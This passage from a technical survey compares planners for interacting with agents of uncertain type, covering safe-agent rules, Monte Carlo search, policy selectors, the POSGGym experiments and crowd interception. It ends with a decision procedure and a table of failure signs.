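The next table gives the average path length, first against goal-directed agents and then against chasing agents. A trip with a collision counts as the maximum length allowed, which is 48 steps on the 12 × 12 maps, 144 with 20 agents and 256 with 50.

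| Map | Enhanced safe agent | Fixed-belief MDP, replanned | Exhaustive search | Monte Carlo search (PUCT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8, 2 agents | 4.95 / 5.18 | 4.76 / 4.96 | 4.74 / 5.32 | 5.47 / 6.93 |
| 12 × 12, 2 agents | 7.14 / 7.75 | too slow | 7.13 / 8.41 | 8.27 / 11.92 |
| 12 × 12, 4 agents | 8.44 / 11.76 | too slow | 8.26 / 13.65 | 11.71 / 18.54 |
| 18 × 18, 20 agents | 35.52 / 40.62 | too slow | too slow | 56.04 / 64.02 |
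| 32 × 32, 50 agents | 74.60 / 79.84 | too slow | too slow | 119.26 / 132.87 |

Against goal-directed agents on the three smaller maps, the exhaustive search did slightly better than the enhanced safe agent, but the differences are within sampling error. With four agents, for example, the gap is 0.18 steps, and each average has a standard error of almost 0.2. The search was clearly better in self-play with four agents, at 9.56 steps compared with 11.59 for the enhanced safe agent.

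Search improved the planners it was added to. On the 12 × 12 map with two agents, it cut the trained policy's average against chasing agents from 17.1 steps to 10.1, and the average for following equilibrium paths from 16.8 to 8.4. The paths became slightly longer but had far fewer collisions.

With 20 or 50 agents, the enhanced safe agent did much better than Monte Carlo search. If a successful trip with 20 agents takes about 13 steps, the averages against goal-directed agents imply that the safe agent failed on about one trip in six and the search on about one in three. The search ran only 80 simulations per move with 20 agents, which had about 10¹⁴ joint actions, and 100 with 50 agents, which had about 10³⁵. The safe agent checked each neighbour separately and needed a few thousandths of a second.

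The safe agent also doesn't depend on its list of types, so it coped well with agents that chased it. Zhu and Lin compare it to a minimax search, which plans for the worst move the others could make. Planners that updated their beliefs treated the chasing as travel towards some cell. Zhu and Lin report that keeping the initial uniform belief is sometimes better against chasing agents.

This task favours caution because waiting delays an agent by one step, while a collision ruins the whole trip. On the bridge, an agent that applied the same rule would always take the detour and earn 2, whereas the Bayes-optimal plan earns 3.2 at even odds. In a task where agents must lift something together, avoiding every risky action could prevent them from ever finishing.

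The ordinary safe agent also gets stuck if another agent stops on its only shortest path. The enhanced version assumes that an agent that has stood still for long enough has reached its goal. Against goal-directed agents on the smallest map, the enhanced version averaged 4.95 steps and the ordinary one 7.33. But in self-play with 50 agents, the enhanced version averaged 209 steps and the ordinary one 77, probably because copies of the enhanced agent also stand still while waiting for others to move.

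Zhu and Lin give an example in which looking further ahead helps. With three other agents in the way, the safe agent got stuck and the enhanced one waited until the others had stopped. An agent that searched one step ahead turned aside late, and the one using Monte Carlo search turned aside much earlier.

### Identifying the type and playing the matching response

Another way to save computation during play is to prepare a response to each type in advance, then identify the type and play the matching response. *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues, 2026) tests this rule in a game where two pursuers try to catch an evader on a 25 × 25 grid. One pursuer flies above the buildings with a wide view, and the other moves at the evader's height and can catch it. Obstacles often hide the evader. The pursuers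 share everything they see, so they act as a single planner.

The evader reasons at one of nine levels, from 0 to 8, and keeps the same level throughout an episode. Kalanther and colleagues trained nine pursuer policies, each an approximate best response to one evader level. At every step, a network called a selector reads the pursuers' history and chooses which of the nine policies supplies the next move. They compared three selectors:

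- a classifier trained to identify the evader's level from games in which the pursuers never switched policy;
- a classifier trained for the same purpose on games in which it chose the pursuers' policies itself;
- a selector trained by reinforcement learning to earn the highest return, whether or not it identifies the level.

The classifiers always play the response that matches the level they predict is most likely. The selector trained for return earned 11.2% more than the classifier trained on its own games and 19.8% more than the other classifier.

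The first reason is that the best response to the most likely type may not be the best response to the belief. On the bridge with one step left and $p = 0.6$, the agent is probably courteous. The best response to a courteous agent is to cross, but under this belief crossing earns 1.6 on average, while the detour earns 2. Classification accuracy counts all errors equally, although mistaking a pushy agent for a courteous one loses more reward than the reverse.

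The second reason is that switching policies mid-game leads to situations that were absent from the new policy's training. Kalanther and colleagues tested this by revealing the evader's true level after a delay and playing the matching response from then on. The later they revealed the level, the worse the pursuers did, and with a long enough delay the pursuers did worse than those using the selector trained for return, which never received the true level.

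Better identification helped. The classifier trained on its own games generally became more accurate as a game went on, while the other classifier's accuracy started to fall after about five steps. But the selector trained for return chose the matching policy only some of the time, and late in the game it did so no more often than a random choice would. The choice of policy mattered, since playing the matching response from the start improved the win rate against its own evader by an average of 32%.

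The selector also reached about the same return as a policy trained directly on the pursuers' moves, with 60% fewer training steps. Kalanther and colleagues don't count the steps used to train the library, because they say both methods rely on the same set of levels. By their definition of the levels, however, no evader policy depends on the top two pursuer policies, so only the selector needs them. Training these two took 40 million steps, while the selector saved at most 24 million, or 60% of the direct policy's budget of 40 million.

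A selector can only choose moves that some policy in its library would make. With only the bold and cautious policies from the earlier bridge example, it could never wait. In the experiments, the evader always came from the list used in training. Kalanther and colleagues did not compare the selector with a planner that searches over beliefs.

### Familiar and unfamiliar partners

Schwartz, Newbury and colleagues (2025), in *POSGGym*, tested what happens when the other agent's policy is not among those the planner was given. They used five partially observable games: meeting at a location, driving, collecting food, hunting prey, and pursuit and evasion (where the planner played each side in turn). Each game had two separate sets of five or six policies. The planner received one set in advance and then met agents from either that set or the other. It always had a correct model of the environment.

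They tested four kinds of planner:

- two that search with the list of types: I-POMCP, which uses random rollouts, and POTMMCP, which is guided by its library of policies;
- two that search without the list: POMCP, which assumed that the other agent acts at random, and a nested planner that modelled it as a planner in its own right;
- a policy trained by reinforcement learning as a best response to the whole set;
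- a combination in which the trained policy guides the search.

Training each policy took up to 48 hours on 32 processors and a graphics card, while the search planners had between 0.1 and 20 seconds per move. At 20 seconds each, 8,640 moves take 48 hours of elapsed time, so training in advance makes more sense for a planner that will make many moves.

When the other agent came from the known set, the combination did best on average if it had enough time. The trained policy also beat every search-only planner on average, except POTMMCP, which caught up at 20 seconds per move. In four of the six settings, though, at least one search-only planner did at least as well as the trained policy.

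In driving, the trained policy crashed in 4.14% of episodes. The methods that used search crashed less often, with I-POMCP at 0.98%, the combination at 0.46% and POTMMCP at 0.12%. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that the trained policy failed in situations that were rare in training, whereas a search computes a new action in any situation.

The search did poorly in two settings. In the food game, the planner started with about 5 million possible states, but its particle filter held at most 2,320 particles. Many features of the state never change, which makes particle deprivation permanent. Search combined with the trained policy got worse with more time, because a longer search relies less on the trained policy and more on the wrong belief. In the evasion setting, the goal was many steps away, and searches too shallow to reach it only avoided the pursuer. The trained policy overcame this,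 but needed ten times as many training steps as the pursuer's policy.

Against unfamiliar agents, every method that used the list earned much less. Combining search with the trained policy did worse than the trained policy alone in four of the six settings, and search alone did no better than the trained policy in five. Extra planning time did not reliably help.

The wrong list also distorted the planner's belief about the state, even though its model of the environment was perfect. The planner had to infer what it couldn't see partly from the other agent's actions, as in the earlier example of a driver who yields to a cyclist in the fog. The trained policy doesn't compute a belief, which may be why it lost less.

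POMCP and the nested planner, which don't use the list, generally did worse than the others, even against unfamiliar agents. The gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar partners depends on the policies in these sets, and Schwartz and colleagues expect that a larger or more varied set could narrow it.

If the planner meets the same agent many times, it can learn that agent's policy directly. *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) tested this against a fixed opponent over 4,680 hands of Leduc poker, a small version of poker. It measured regret, which is how much less a player earns than the best response would. Against opponents that the strategy library could represent, one method's regret, on a normalised scale, fell below 0.01 within 110 hands. Against other opponents, estimating the strategy directly worked better than relying on the library.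 Playing at random a tenth of the time to gather information raised one method's average regret against these other opponents from 0.49 to 1.4.

### What to settle before the search begins

When time is short, a designer may settle part of the plan first and search over the rest. Gupta, Aladum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Goal Delivery*, measured how much this hurts performance for a simulated robot that has to reach a moving person in a crowd of up to 200. Each passer-by heads for one of four corners, and the robot keeps a belief about which. It has half a second to choose each move and searches over the behaviour of only the six nearest people.

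In the sequential version, the robot first computes a path and then searches only over its speed along that path. In the joint version, it searches over steering and speed together, with about ten actions to consider instead of four. Fewer actions allow a deeper search, so it wasn't obvious which version would do better.

The two versions performed about equally with 50 people, but the joint search did better as the crowd grew. Gupta and colleagues count an interception as safe if the robot, while moving, never comes within a metre of anybody except its target. With 200 people, the joint search intercepted the target safely in 97% of 500 trials. The sequential version did so in 66% of trials when its path allowed for the target's movement and 44% when it didn't. It recomputed the path at every step, but a robot that can only slow down along a given path has few ways around a dense group.

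The simulated people walked towards their corners in the way the robot assumed and did not react to the robot. The result is therefore about using limited time when the list of types is correct, and doesn't show how the robot would cope with real crowds.

### A decision procedure

1. Estimate the size of the problem. Run a point-based solver such as HSVI or SARSOP for as long as is practical. If its upper and lower bounds on the value meet, or nearly meet, at the starting belief, use its policy. This is most likely with a few thousand hidden states, a short encounter or few reachable beliefs. If the bounds stay apart, keep the partial solution as a heuristic for a search during play. For about a million states and three agents, Zhu and Lin recommend an exhaustive search two steps deep, guided by equilibrium paths. With 20 or more agents, start with a simple rule like the safe agent's and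 require any search to beat it.

2. Count the time per move and the number of moves. If the planner has only milliseconds, it needs a trained policy or a simple rule. With half a second, it can search over the nearest agents, but should keep every action that it may need. With several seconds, it can use a trained policy to guide a Monte Carlo search. Training in advance is worth more if the planner will face the same kind of problem thousands of times.

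3. Find the actions that can't be undone. If a mistake costs only a step or two, a fixed-belief planner that replans is often enough. If an action ends the encounter or does lasting harm, the planner should consider what it could learn before taking it. That requires at least one belief update in the search, which QMDP and the fixed-belief MDP don't have. The designer can also forbid actions whose worst outcome is unacceptable, as the safe agent does.

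4. Test how far to trust the list of types. Hold some policies back, as Schwartz and colleagues did, and measure how much the return falls against them. If it falls a lot, widen the list, rely more on a policy trained against many partners and less on a long search, or use a cautious rule. If the planner will meet the same agent hundreds of times, let it estimate that agent's policy directly.

When the designer doubts that the list is complete, a rough estimate of the chance of meeting an unlisted agent can be enough to make the choice. In the bridge example with even odds, the best plan earns 3.2, but it earns −11 against the earlier agent that yields once and then refuses. If the planner meets such an agent with probability $q$, the plan earns $3.2 - 14.2q$ on average, while the detour always earns 2. The detour is better once $q$ exceeds about 8%.

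### Signs that the choice was wrong

Some failures show up in tests before the planner meets a real agent, and others only during play.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The solver's bounds stay far apart | The problem is too large to solve in advance | Use the partial solution to guide a search |
| Returns fall as planning time rises | The belief is wrong | Add particles or widen the list of types |
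| The planner avoids danger until time runs out | The search can't see as far as the goal | Guide it with a trained policy |
| An action keeps its value when the designer hides what it reveals | The planner ignores the value of learning | Add a belief update to the search |
| Returns are good on average, with rare disasters | Training seldom covered those situations | Add a search or forbid the worst actions |
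| The other agent's actions don't match the predictions | The true policy is not on the list | Widen the list or fall back on a cautious rule |

QMDP showed the fourth sign on the bridge, where it valued waiting equally whether or not it could see the other agent.

Detecting the last sign requires the check against the record described earlier, since the belief only compares the candidates with one another. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) describes tests that make this check on an agent's recent actions. Suppose the planner meets the same agent repeatedly, is sure that it is courteous, and rejects that belief if the agent yields in six or fewer of ten meetings. A courteous agent fails this test 1.3% of the time, and an agent that yields 55% of the time fails it 73% of the time.

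Repeating the test makes false alarms more common. Over ten separate sets of ten moves, a courteous agent would fail at least once about 12% of the time. Most types are also harder to test, because their action probabilities change with the history. Albrecht (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, handles this by learning during the interaction how much the test score should vary if the model is correct. The method becomes accurate as observations accumulate, so it helps a planner with many moves to make but not one that must decide when it first meets a stranger.
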